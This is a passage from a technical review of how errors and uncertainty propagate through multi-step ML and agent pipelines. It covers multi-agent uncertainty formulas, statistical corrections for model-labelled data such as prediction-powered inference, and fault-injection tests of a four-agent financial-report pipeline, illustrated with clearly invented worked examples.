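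Removing the inherited part lowered the AUROC by 4 to 7 percentage points on the Linux tasks. This drop probably overstates the value of the inherited part, because the reduced version averaged 0.718, which is worse than plain entropy. The full version's gain of 2.3 points over plain entropy is a better guide. A five-step task requires about 500 sampled decisions, though the sampling-based scores in the comparison used the same samples.

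An earlier method, SAUP, learns how much weight to give each step's uncertainty. Duan and colleagues point out that it needs runs from the same kind of task, already marked right or wrong.

### Passing risk along a graph of agents

UProp follows one agent through a sequence of steps. In systems with several agents, one agent may read messages from many others. PropUQ-MAS, the method of Liu and colleagues, treats each message as a point in a graph and draws an arrow from it to every later message that uses it. The estimated probability that a message is wrong is

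r = 1 − (1 − u) · Π (1 − αₚ·rₚ)

Here u is the probability that the agent makes a mistake of its own. This probability can come from the agent's stated confidence or its token probabilities. For each earlier message p that the agent reads, rₚ is the probability that the message is wrong, and αₚ is the probability that the agent accepts the message if it is wrong. The agent itself reports how far it accepted each message. Under the formula, the agent's message is correct only if the agent makes no mistake of its own and accepts no wrong message.

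In one example, four painters each worked 3/8 of a day for three weeks, and the question was how many hours each painter worked. The answer is 189. Two agents wrongly divided this by four and got 47.25, while a third got it right. A fourth agent read all three answers, chose 47.25, and put its uncertainty at only 0.10.

| Earlier answer | Probability of being wrong | Acceptance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
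| 47.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 47.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 189 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |

The combined uncertainty is 1 − 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 = 0.469. A gate that accepted only answers with uncertainty below 0.2 would have accepted this one based on the agent's own estimate but rejected it based on the combined estimate.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic, programming and medical questions, with four small models and three ways of connecting the agents. In the main results, which cover three of the models, the combined score for the final answer had a higher AUROC than the last agent's own score in 52 of 54 comparisons. The median relative gain was 7.3%, which would raise an AUROC of 0.60 to about 0.64. In one of the best cases, with Qwen3-8B agents working in sequence on medical questions, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.600 to 0.791.

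Most of this gain seems to come from simply passing on the earlier uncertainty. When Liu and colleagues set every acceptance to 1, the AUROC fell by 0.015 or less in eight of nine tests. The reported acceptance was still informative. Where an earlier message was wrong, agents repeated its error 5% of the time at the lowest levels of acceptance and 97% at the highest.

The formula assumes that errors in different messages are independent. If two agents that read the same bad scan each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and are always wrong together, an agent that accepts both answers and adds no mistakes is also wrong 20% of the time, but the formula gives 36%. The formula also doesn't lower the estimated risk when answers agree. An agent that reads three matching answers gets a higher estimate than one that reads a single answer, although independent agents that agree are usually more reliable.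 The tests measured only ranking, so they don't show that an estimated risk of 0.469 means a 46.9% chance of error.

### How a score loses its meaning

Even a perfectly calculated score can mislead if the next step misinterprets it. Xia and colleagues propose tracking not only the number but also what the score is about, what decision it guides, where it is available, whose uncertainty it expresses and who uses it. Any of these can change when a score passes from one program to another, even if the number stays the same.

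One of their examples is an assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. An employee asks whether a contractor can have an exception for buying a laptop. The assistant searches the company's rules and finds the limits for employees but hardly anything about contractors. A model drafts an answer and scores it. At first only the model uses this score. Then the surrounding program uses it to decide whether to send the answer to a person. Later the employee may see it as a warning, and an audit log may record it.

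Suppose the score is 0.9 and measures whether the draft agrees with the rules the search found. The employee could easily take it to mean a 90% chance that the exception is allowed, even though the search may have missed the relevant rule. An auditor who averages the scores of 10,000 answers might then conclude that the assistant is 90% reliable, and use this to decide whether it can work without supervision. Recalibrating the original score wouldn't correct these misunderstandings.

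The same thing can happen with invoices. An extraction program may use 0.97 as the probability that the digits match the scan, while the payment program treats it as the probability that the company owes this amount. Last month's balance can have a 0.97 probability of matching the scan and almost no chance of being the amount owed. A safer interface would include the value, its likely alternatives, the source document, what the score refers to and which version of the model produced it. Xia and colleagues present their framework as a way to describe systems, so it isn't evidence that such labels reduce errors.

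Passing more detailed information about uncertainty between steps takes more data and computation. A full description of how the errors in 1,000 amounts are related needs 499,500 covariances, one for each pair. UP-MapReduce leaves out covariances between inputs to separate parts of a calculation, partly because sharing them would slow the system down. Attaching the scan's identifier to each value requires less data and still shows which values may be wrong together.

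Xia and colleagues also write that more expressive scores are harder to make compatible with existing software. If one program in the middle of a pipeline accepts only a single number, it drops the alternatives and the score, and a human reviewer at the end can't recover them. Every program in between therefore has to change, and a learned step may need retraining. The payment program must still transfer one amount, so somebody has to decide how much uncertainty should trigger a review before payment.

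## Correcting statistics computed from model-labelled data

Some pipelines produce a statistic as their final output. A political scientist might have a model mark which of several thousand speeches attack an opponent, then calculate the share that do or test whether one party makes more attacks. Although one wrong label barely changes the result, the errors together can distort it. A researcher can correct for that distortion without finding out which labels are wrong.

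### Why accurate labels can give a wrong result

In an invented example, two parties give 1,000 speeches each, and 20% of each party's speeches contain an attack. The model labels 90% of each party's speeches correctly. Its errors are 100 harmless speeches marked as attacks for party A and 100 missed attacks for party B.

| | Party A | Party B | Both parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of attacks | 20% | 20% | 20% |
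| Share according to the model | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Correct labels | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The researcher finds a difference of 20 percentage points where there is none. Its standard error is only about 1.7 points, so the difference would pass any significance test. Labelling more speeches would shrink the standard error but not the false difference. The overall share is exactly right, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

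Errors that are equally common in both parties instead shrink the measured difference between them. Suppose attacks make up 40% of one party's speeches and 20% of the other's, and the model mislabels a random 10% of attacks and 10% of harmless speeches in each party. The measured shares are then 42% and 26%, and the difference falls from 20 points to 16. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) likewise distinguishes random errors, which weaken associations, from systematic errors, which can distort them in a particular direction.

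In a simulation by Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, 90% of the labels were correct, but the 95% intervals from a regression on those labels contained the true value only 40% of the time. (A 95% interval is a range calculated so that it should contain the true value in 95% of studies.)

When comparing shares between two groups, if 95% of the labels in each group are correct, each share is off by at most 5 percentage points and the difference by at most 10. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) therefore overstates the risk for this kind of comparison when it warns that even 95% accuracy can cause arbitrary bias. But many effects in social science are smaller than 10 points, so the bias could still create a false effect or reverse a real one.

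The result can also depend on which model the researcher uses. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that even frontier models label the same texts differently, and that their different errors lead to different estimates.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to measure the model's error, then subtracts that error from the statistic computed from the model's labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it for many kinds of statistics in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). For an average, it is the same as the difference estimator, an older method from survey research.

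Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model labels 10,000 texts and marks 30% of them as positive. People label 500 further texts from the same source. On those 500, the model marks 31% as positive and people mark 36%. The model's share is therefore about 5 points too low, and the corrected estimate is 30% + 5% = 35%. As a formula,

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)

The first sum covers the N texts that only the model has labelled, and the second covers the n texts that people have labelled too. The model's label is f, the human label is y, and both are 1 for positive and 0 for negative.

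The variance of the estimate has a part for each sum:

variance = σ²(f − y)/n + σ²(f)/N

Suppose the model and people disagree on 15% of the 500 texts, or 75 texts. The model misses 50 positives and wrongly marks 25 negatives as positive, which gives the net gap of 5 points. The variance of f − y is then 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and

variance = 0.1475/500 + (0.30 × 0.70)/10,000 = 0.000295 + 0.000021 = 0.000316

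The standard error of the corrected estimate is the square root of its variance, about 1.8 points. The human labels alone give an estimate of 36% with a standard error of √(0.36 × 0.64/500), or about 2.1 points. The correction therefore makes the 500 human labels as informative as about 730 would be without the model. Someone who treated the model's 10,000 labels as correct would report the wrong estimate, 30%, with a standard error of only 0.5 points.

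Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 texts. Even with unlimited model labels, the standard error would fall only to 1.7 points. To reduce it to 1 point, the researcher would need about 1,870 human labels, compared with 2,300 without the model. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing sample sizes in this setting and warns that researchers who treat model labels as true labels will plan studies that are too small.

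If the model is poor, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the human labels alone. In the example, this happens once the model and people disagree on more than about 22% of texts. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the model's labels a weight λ between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the variance. At 0 the estimate ignores the model, and at 1 it matches the original method's. Weighting also helps when the model is good enough for the original method. In the example, the best weight is about 0.66, which gives an estimate of 35.3% and lowers the standard error to 1.6 points.

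The correction has to be made to the statistic the researcher wants. In the two-party example, the model's overall share is already right, so a single correction for all speeches would be about zero and would leave the false 20-point difference between the parties. Measuring and correcting the model's error separately for each party would remove that difference, apart from sampling error. For a regression coefficient, Angelopoulos and colleagues correct the equations that determine the coefficient, which has the same effect.

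The human-labelled texts must also be typical of the rest. If the researcher tries 20 prompts on the 500 texts and keeps the one whose labels best match the human labels, the model will tend to make fewer errors on those texts than on the other 10,000, and the correction may be too small. Choosing the prompt on a separate set of labelled texts avoids this. When a researcher has to train a model from scratch on the human labels, the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) makes better use of them than setting some aside for training.

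### Design-based supervised learning

Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, lets a researcher have people label more texts of one kind than another, for example more speeches by a small party. The researcher must know each text's chance of getting a human label, and that chance must never be zero.

1. The researcher draws the texts for human labelling, each with its known probability π.
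2. A program learns from the human labels to predict what a person would say about a text. It can use the model's label and other facts, such as the party or the year. To avoid predicting texts it has learned from, it splits the data into groups and predicts each group from the others.
3. The program replaces each text's label with a corrected value:

   corrected value = g + (R/π) · (y − g)

Here g is the predicted label, and R is 1 if a person has labelled the text and 0 otherwise. The researcher then runs the regression on the corrected values.

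Individual corrected values can look absurd. Suppose people label 5% of the texts, and the program predicts 0.3 for a text that they would label as positive (1). The corrected value is 0.3 if the text is not labelled and 0.3 + 20 × 0.7 = 14.3 if it is. The average over both possibilities is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 14.3 = 1. This average equals the human label whatever the program predicts, so bad predictions make the result less precise but don't bias it in large samples.

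This method's condition on π fails if a clerk checks only the outputs that a gate rejects, because the accepted outputs then have no chance of getting a human label. Random audits of accepted outputs would fix this, provided the company records each output's probability of being checked.

### Using the model's confidence to choose what people label

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) introduces confidence-driven inference, which uses the model's confidence to decide which texts people should label. Human labels add little information when the model already labels a text correctly.

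The model labels every text and states its confidence in each label. As human labels come in, a program learns how the stated confidence relates to actual errors, so the confidence doesn't have to be calibrated. The program sets each text's chance of a human label in proportion to the square root of its expected squared error. To estimate a share, it calculates

estimate = (1/n) Σ (λ·f + (y − λ·f) · R/π)

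where n is now the number of all texts and λ is the same kind of weight as in *PPI++*. Dividing by π makes up for the uneven selection.

Suppose the model mislabels 5% of 8,000 easy texts and 40% of 2,000 hard ones, and the researcher can pay for 500 human labels. A random sample would contain about 400 easy texts and 100 hard ones. Under the square-root rule, a hard text is 2.8 times as likely to get a human label as an easy one, so people label about 293 easy texts and 207 hard ones. With about 390 labels chosen this way, the researcher can estimate the model's error as precisely as with 500 random ones. In practice, the reduction in labels depends on how well the model's confidence separates hard texts from easy ones.

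Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on studies of politeness, stance and political bias. In the politeness study, they estimated how hedging affects the perceived politeness of 5,480 online requests. The method reduced the number of human labels needed by over 25% in each study.

The weight λ protects against bad model labels but protects less against misleading confidence scores. If the model is most confident where it makes the most errors, people will mostly label texts where it makes fewer errors. The estimate remains unbiased in large samples, but it could be less precise than one computed from human labels on a random sample of texts.

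### How often model labels change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions in social science. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies and had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

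For each hypothesis, they ran one regression on the human labels and others on the models' labels, and treated the conclusion from the human labels as correct. A false positive is a difference that is significant only with the model labels, and a false negative is one that is significant only with the human labels. In a reversal, both results are significant but point in opposite directions. The overall risk is the average of the false positive rate among hypotheses where the human labels show no significant difference and the combined rate of false negatives and reversals among hypotheses where they do.

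| | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 26% | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| False negatives | 59% | 32% | 32% | 93% |
| Reversals | 16% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Overall risk | 50% | 32% | 31% | 53% |

Across the models, false negatives occurred in 31% to 59% of cases. The overall risk ranged from about 5% for recognising humour to over 65% for some models on tasks such as political ideology. On one task, the risk was 50% even though the labels had an accuracy score (weighted F1) of 93%.

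The larger models missed fewer real differences but produced about as many false positives as the smallest Llama model. Random labels produced far fewer false positives, which suggests that the models' errors are often related to the groups being compared, as with the two parties.

A dishonest researcher could also try many models and prompts and report the one that gives the desired result. At least one of the tested combinations produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no difference. This is unsurprising with dozens of attempts, since even 50 independent attempts with a 5% chance of a false positive each would produce at least one 92% of the time. When the choice was restricted to the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%.

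Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompts in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that ordinary preregistration isn't enough, because researchers can privately label the texts with existing models and then register the model and prompts that gave the result they wanted. Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet, as the title proposes, would prevent this.

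### Corrections compared with human labels alone

Baumann and colleagues also compared 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels. They combined three ways of selecting texts for people to label with three ways of using the labels: alone, mixed with the model's labels, or in a statistical correction (design-based supervised learning or confidence-driven inference). For approaches that used model labels, they also tried three ways of choosing the model.

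Replacing some model labels with human ones, without further correction, left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. Confidence-driven inference lowered it to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it considerably. But these corrections raised the false negative rate by up to 60 percentage points compared with using the mixed labels uncorrected.

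Much of that increase is unavoidable. A hundred human labels are too few to establish a small difference between two groups, and a correction that uses them to measure the model's errors can't do much better. Analyses of the uncorrected labels detect more real differences partly because their intervals are too narrow, which also makes them detect false ones. Baumann and colleagues call this an inherent statistical trade-off.

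Human labels alone did better than the corrections, which is harder to explain. In theory, a correction with a well-chosen weight should be no less precise than the same human labels alone, at least in large samples. With 100 human labels and no model, false positives were around 10%. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than for any approach that used a model. The method of selecting texts also made little difference, so the advantage of choosing them by confidence hardly showed up in these tests.

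In the blog post *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card says the biggest surprise was how poorly the corrections performed, and he suspects that a few cases may be distorting the average. He also cites a study by Yang, Xu and others, which concluded that design-based supervised learning usually needs about 800 to 1,000 human labels before it helps.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) tested corrections on four datasets with four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. It measured how far each method's regression coefficients were from those computed with expert labels for every text. Averaged over datasets and models, prediction-powered inference came closer than estimates from the sample's expert labels alone, at every sample size. Design-based supervised learning was usually closer still, but on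 a dataset about misinformation it was worse than both, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

These results may be compatible with those of Baumann and colleagues, who didn't test prediction-powered inference in its original form and counted significant results instead of measuring distances. A correction can bring a coefficient closer to the truth and still leave it just short of statistical significance. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues also used at least 200 expert labels because the corrections became unstable below that number, whereas Baumann and colleagues went as low as 25. With fewer than 200 human labels, a researcher has little reason to expect a correction to help. With 200 or more, prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight seems the safer choice, and reporting the result from the human labels alone next to it requires no extra labelling.

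### Doubts about the size of the risk

Card's other objections concern the risk figures. About half of the hypotheses split the texts by features such as length or the presence of a keyword. Such a feature can influence the model's labels directly, which may produce more false differences than a typical research question would. He also notes that nearly any two groups of texts differ at least slightly, so some "false positives" may be real differences that the human-labelled data were too small to reveal. He would have preferred more random splits, where any systematic difference is certain to be false.

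A check by Baumann and colleagues partly supports him. When the model's labels led to a different conclusion, the estimates from human and model labels differed significantly in only 58% to 66% of cases. In the others, similar estimates may have fallen on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The 31% risk therefore overstates how often the best models seriously distort a result, though the problem remains.

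The human labels may also be wrong, and all three corrections move the result towards those labels, including their mistakes. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, but this doesn't catch errors that the annotators share, and the remaining texts may be easier than those in a real study. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses errors in the human labels.

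The 18 models, which include GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, Qwen and Gemma, are also old now, so the figures may not apply to current models. Newer models probably miss fewer real differences, since the larger models in the study did. There is less reason to expect them to produce fewer false positives, since these hardly changed with model size.

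## Testing a mitigation on the whole pipeline

A mitigation can work well on one step and still barely improve the final result. A later step might have corrected or ignored the errors it catches anyway, or might handle the corrected output badly. To measure how much the mitigation helps, an engineer has to run the whole pipeline with and without it and compare the final results.

### What to compare the mitigation with

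Suppose the company with 1,000 invoices, 100 of them misread, adds an automatic second reading. A gate picks out the 200 amounts with scores below 0.90, and a stronger model reads those invoices again. It returns an amount or, if it can't determine one, leaves the field blank for a clerk to fill in. Wrong payments fall from 100 to 42.

This result doesn't show that the score is useful, because a second reading of 200 random invoices would also have fixed some errors. It also doesn't show that the company spent its money well. If the first reading costs 1 unit per invoice and the second costs 5, the second reading raised the total cost from 1,000 units to 2,000. For the same price, the company could have replaced the first model with one that costs 2 units per invoice.

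The next table compares these options using invented numbers, assuming that the stronger model does equally well on random invoices and that the clerk fills in every blank correctly. A wrong payment again costs €200, and a blank costs €5, like any other review. The options in the last three columns have the same running cost.

| | No mitigation | Second reading of low scores | Second reading at random | Better first model |
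|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 0 | 48 | 12 | 62 |
| Errors removed without replacement | 0 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 36 | 84 | 38 |
| New errors | 0 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Correct amounts rejected | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Wrong payments | 100 | 42 | 93 | 50 |
| Cost of wrong payments and blanks | €20,000 | €8,510 | €18,665 | €10,000 |

Second readings of randomly chosen invoices prevent only 7 wrong payments, while the gate prevents 58, so the score accounts for the other 51. The better first model comes fairly close to the gate on cost, and would be cheaper if it misread 42 invoices instead of 50.

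Another useful comparison is to give the later steps perfect input, for instance by having people type in the true amounts. If 15 payments still went to the wrong bank account, reading the amounts more accurately could not prevent those errors. Sun and colleagues made this kind of comparison by replacing recognised text with a perfect transcript.

Separate counts matter because the five outcomes have different consequences. A blank does little harm if a clerk sees it, but a program that adds up the amounts may treat it as zero. New errors affect suppliers whom the company used to pay correctly. Rejected correct amounts take up the clerk's time.

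To get these counts, the company has to follow each invoice through both versions of the pipeline instead of comparing totals. This also makes the test more sensitive, because invoices with the same result in both versions don't show which version is better. Here the gate removed 64 errors and added 6.

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the totals would vary somewhat even if nothing had changed. Running the unchanged pipeline twice shows how large this variation is.

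### Injected and natural errors

When errors are rare, a random test contains too few of them to measure much. Fault injection solves this by inserting known errors into the pipeline. The tester knows where each error started and what the correct value was, so they can easily trace what happened to it.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat error injection as a form of accelerated testing, in which engineers put a product under unusual stress to see its failures sooner. They describe a 2024 study in which Fenglian Pan and others inserted errors into the object-detection and positioning modules of a simulated self-driving car, then recorded the errors that followed. A model in which one module's error could trigger errors in another fitted the data better than models that treated the modules as independent.

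Injected errors may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones. Suppose all the injected errors are swapped digits, and a mitigation catches 80% of them. Of 100 natural errors, 40 are misread digits and 60 are real amounts copied from the wrong place on the page. If the mitigation catches 80% of the misread digits but only 20% of the copied amounts, it catches 44 of the 100 natural errors.

The company could inject both kinds of error and weight the results by how common each kind is. It would still need a sample of natural errors to learn those proportions and to check that the mitigation catches natural and injected errors of the same kind equally often. Many recent tests of AI agents also use faults constructed by the researchers. Pan and colleagues say such tests can reveal how failures happen, but field observations have to confirm the results before they can be used to estimate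 failure rates.

An inserted error can also leave traces that a natural one wouldn't. If a tester changes an invoice's total after extraction, a simple sum check finds the error, but the same check misses a total that the model calculated from a misread line item.

### Wrong numbers in a chain of four agents

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, used fault injection to test where checks work best in a pipeline. Their pipeline uses four agents to write financial reports. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into a text of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks that the text is consistent. Only the Researcher sees the filings.

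The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about real filings, and 140 of the questions had suitable numbers. A program inserted 346 errors into the Researcher's output, two or three per question. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40% and shifted percentages by 3 to 12 points.

In one example, a company's cost of goods sold was $63.1 billion, but the Researcher reports it as $71.2 billion. The Analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the Writer attributes the rise to supply-chain problems, and the Reviewer approves the text because it is consistent.

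The first experiment used two detectors to measure how easy the errors were to find at each stage. GPT-4o had no access to the true figures and had to judge what looked suspicious. A simple program compared numbers with reference data, including the Researcher's text from before the errors were added.

| Share of the 346 errors detected | Researcher | Analyst | Writer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
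| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 60.4% | 53.2% | 50.9% |
| Number matching | 91.9% | 73.1% | 65.0% | 67.1% |
| Either | 97.7% | 84.4% | 76.3% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that each rewrite makes an error harder to recognise, and that 23.7% of the errors survived undetected in the final text. This is plausible, but a detector also can't find a number that the Writer left out. In a later experiment with a different model and no checks, 96.8% of the wrong numbers appeared in the Researcher's text and only 65.9% in the Writer's. Some of the decline in detection therefore probably comes from errors that were no longer in the text. An omitted number can still do harm because the Writer may keep a conclusion based on it.

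A better judge helps to some extent. When judges were given the Researcher's text, where errors are easiest to find, Llama-3-70B found 51.4% of the errors, Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0%, and three other models found between 72% and 76%. Singh and Pawar don't report how often the judges flagged correct numbers, so some of the difference could come from some models flagging more numbers overall. Wrong dollar amounts were harder to find than wrong percentages, presumably because a company's cost figure can be 20% too high and still look reasonable.

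### Checks at every handoff

The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all the agents and compared three versions of the pipeline. The first had no checks, the second had a number-matching check after the last agent, and the third had the same kind of check at each of the three handoffs between agents. The handoff checks marked wrong numbers and added an instruction for the next agent to use the corrected figure.

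| | No check | Final check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Neither | 12.7% | 15.3% | 29.8% |
| Reports free of injected errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality of the text, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The "neither" row is the remainder, assuming that no error counts as both surviving and corrected. It corresponds to errors removed without replacement.

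Checks at every handoff clearly reduced the number of surviving errors. 163 errors survived only without the checks, and 9 survived only with them. (The appendix swaps these two labels, but only this reading fits the survival rates.) The statistical tests assume that errors in the same report are independent, which they aren't, but the difference is far too large for that to matter. The checks needed no model calls and added about 0.9 seconds in total, while each agent took 3 to 5 seconds.

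The checks were much better at removing errors than at correcting them. They caught 266 of the 346 errors, but in 87 of those cases (32.7%) the wrong number disappeared without the right one replacing it. The correction rate was 54.0%, but 26.6% of the errors counted as corrected with no check at all, so the checks themselves added about 27 percentage points. The later agents couldn't look up the true figures, so perhaps the figures behind those unchecked corrections also appeared elsewhere in the Researcher's text.

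The quality score was 3.93 with checks at every handoff and 4.44 with the final check. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower score mainly to the missing numbers. They note that the score measures only whether a text is consistent, so a gap lowers it but a false number does not. They expect the handoff checks to come out ahead on a score that also measured factual accuracy, which seems likely because those checks left many more reports free of injected errors.

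The handoff checks lowered the quality score by 0.23 compared with the pipeline without checks, but the true size of this loss is uncertain. Reports that went through the final check scored 0.28 higher than reports with no check, even though the final check changed nothing in them. That difference can only come from variation between runs or in the scoring, and the same variation could account for the 0.23 drop.

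Singh and Pawar also report that only 1 of the 266 interventions rejected a correct value. But the checks caught exactly 266 injected errors, so this analysis doesn't seem to include the many correct numbers elsewhere in the reports. It is therefore unclear how many correct outputs the checks rejected, which is one of the five counts that a sound test needs.

### Was it the placement?

Singh and Pawar's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than the method. They write that their design "isolates placement as the sole variable", but the checks at the handoffs could lead to corrections and the final check could not. A check that can't change the report will leave its errors in place wherever it runs. The 58.4% survival rate is therefore best treated as the result of a second run without checks, and the 2.3-percentage-point improvement as chance.

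A fairer test would let the final check return the report to the Writer with the same instructions, and that check might do quite well. In the first experiment, number matching still flagged 67.1% of the errors in the last text, while the handoff checks in the main experiment caught 76.9%. The comparison is rough because the models and matching tolerances differed, but it suggests that where the checks are placed explains much less than the full 42-point difference.

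The claim that errors become nearly impossible to catch late in the pipeline has a similar problem. The check after the Researcher flagged 75.4% of the errors, the check after the Analyst 51.7% and the check after the Writer 10.7%, from which Singh and Pawar infer that 89.3% of errors escape at that last point. But the earlier checks had removed most of the wrong numbers by then, leaving only 24.6% in the text, so the last check may have flagged more than 40% of those that remained. In the first experiment, where no earlier check had removed anything, number matching flagged 65.0% of the errors at the same point.

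They also advise that the first check is worth more than the other two combined. It flagged nearly all the errors that any check flagged, but flagging an error doesn't always remove it. After the first check, 70.2% of the wrong numbers were still in the Analyst's text, compared with 92.2% without checks. After the second check, 24.6% were in the Writer's text, compared with 65.9% without checks. Nearly half of the improvement therefore appeared only after a second warning, though that part could be a delayed effect of the first warning. A run with only the first check would have settled the question.

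Multiplying the three escape rates gives a predicted survival rate of 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%, but the measured rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to reformatted and rounded numbers that the checks failed to match. A more basic problem is that the formula treats the checks as independent. If they were, the other two would have caught about 48 of the 85 errors that the first check missed. They caught about 5, probably because all three used the same matching program and missed the same kinds of errors. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying rates this way without evidence that the components fail independently.

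All three checks missed 23.1% of the errors. The survival rate was lower because some wrong numbers drop out of the text even when no check removes them, as they did in the pipeline without checks. The prediction was therefore this close only because two mistakes partly offset each other.

The checks' reference data are another reason for caution. A company could compare its reports with the original filings, but it wouldn't have a list of the right numbers for each question. A natural error might also be a real figure from the wrong year, which number matching could accept if it appears anywhere in the reference data. The tests also didn't include errors smaller than 5%, and errors within the checks' 2% tolerance would pass.

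The experiment shows that corrections at the handoffs work well when good reference data are available. It's also reasonable to check a number before other steps use it, though the benefit of an early check over an equally powerful late one has yet to be measured.

### When a better step makes the pipeline worse

Sometimes an improvement to one step makes the final result worse. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-defeating improvement if the result is still worse after engineers retrain the later models on the new input.

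They found it in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras. For each point in the scene, one model estimates the disparity, which is how far the point shifts between the left and right images. A program converts the disparities into distances, and a detector uses the distances to find objects. The researchers compared two versions of the disparity model and retrained the detectors for each one.

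The new version lowered the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the average precision of car detection (out of 100, higher is better) fell from 39.91 to 38.75. The score for a second type of detector fell from 33.64 to 32.78. These changes are small and reported without margins of error, so the car result alone would be weak evidence. The first detector scored 68.06 with perfect disparities, so better input could have helped a great deal, although this reduction in error did not.

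This is probably because different errors matter in the two steps. Distance is a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, an object at 10 metres has a disparity of 40 and an object at 50 metres has a disparity of 8. Reading each disparity as 1 too low puts the near object 0.26 metres too far away and the distant one 7.1 metres too far away. The researchers had trained the old model to minimise errors in distance, which gave more weight to distant points. They trained the new one to minimise errors in disparity, and it did better within 20 metres but worse beyond that, where most of the cars are.

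The new model was therefore better only by the measure the researchers used. If they had measured errors in distance instead, it might well have looked worse.

Wu and colleagues divide the final error, beyond what the best possible system would make, into three parts:

final error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

- The upstream error is what remains even if the later step makes the best possible use of its input. It rises when the input loses information that the later step needs, which is the likely explanation for the cars.
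- The approximation error arises when the later model is too simple to make full use of its input. For example, a model that can only separate two groups with a straight line may do worse when more accurate input puts them on either side of a curve.
- The estimation error arises when the later model could make good use of the input but has too few or unsuitable training examples to learn how.

Better training data can reduce the estimation error, although retraining can't restore lost information. The researchers fixed pedestrian detection by improving the training data. One detector's score had fallen from 34.42 to 27.64 with the new disparity model, even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparities were more accurate. The training data also included distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier, and this apparently made it harder for the detector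 to learn what a pedestrian looks like.

When Wu and colleagues trained the detectors only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the new disparity model was better than the old one.

| Average precision for nearby pedestrians | Old disparities | New disparities |
|---|---|---|
| First detector, trained on all pedestrians | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| First detector, trained on nearby ones | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Second detector, trained on all pedestrians | 43.02 | 43.10 |
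| Second detector, trained on nearby ones | 44.10 | 46.14 |

The fix improved the second detector's score by about 3 points overall, but only returned the first detector's score to roughly its level before any changes. Someone who compared only the two columns would miss this.

A system with two upstream models has a further risk, because the final result depends on whether the models make the same errors. Suppose two models read each of 1,000 invoices. The company pays automatically when they agree and sends the invoice to a clerk when they disagree. One model misreads 100 invoices, the other misreads 60, and both return the same wrong amount on 6. The company then replaces the weaker model with a newer version of the stronger one. The replacement misreads only 50 invoices, but the other model misreads 45 of those in the same way, so silent failures rise from 6 to 45. At first the change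 looks like a success, because the new model makes fewer errors and the clerk has only 20 disagreements to settle instead of 148. These numbers are invented, but Wu and colleagues describe the same mechanism.

They suggest, but didn't test, that calibrating a model's outputs might limit the harm from replacing the model, since the scores passed to later steps would have a more stable meaning. Training all the models together could also help, but it's often impractical when different teams or companies own them, and later steps may need conflicting things from the same upstream model.

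### Repeated tests of agents

Testing a whole pipeline is harder when it contains agents, which can take a different route each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual success rate from a single run leaves out too much. An agent that always fails on the same 10% of tasks is easier to work with than one that fails on a different 10% each time. The paper proposes separate measures of consistency, robustness and predictability.

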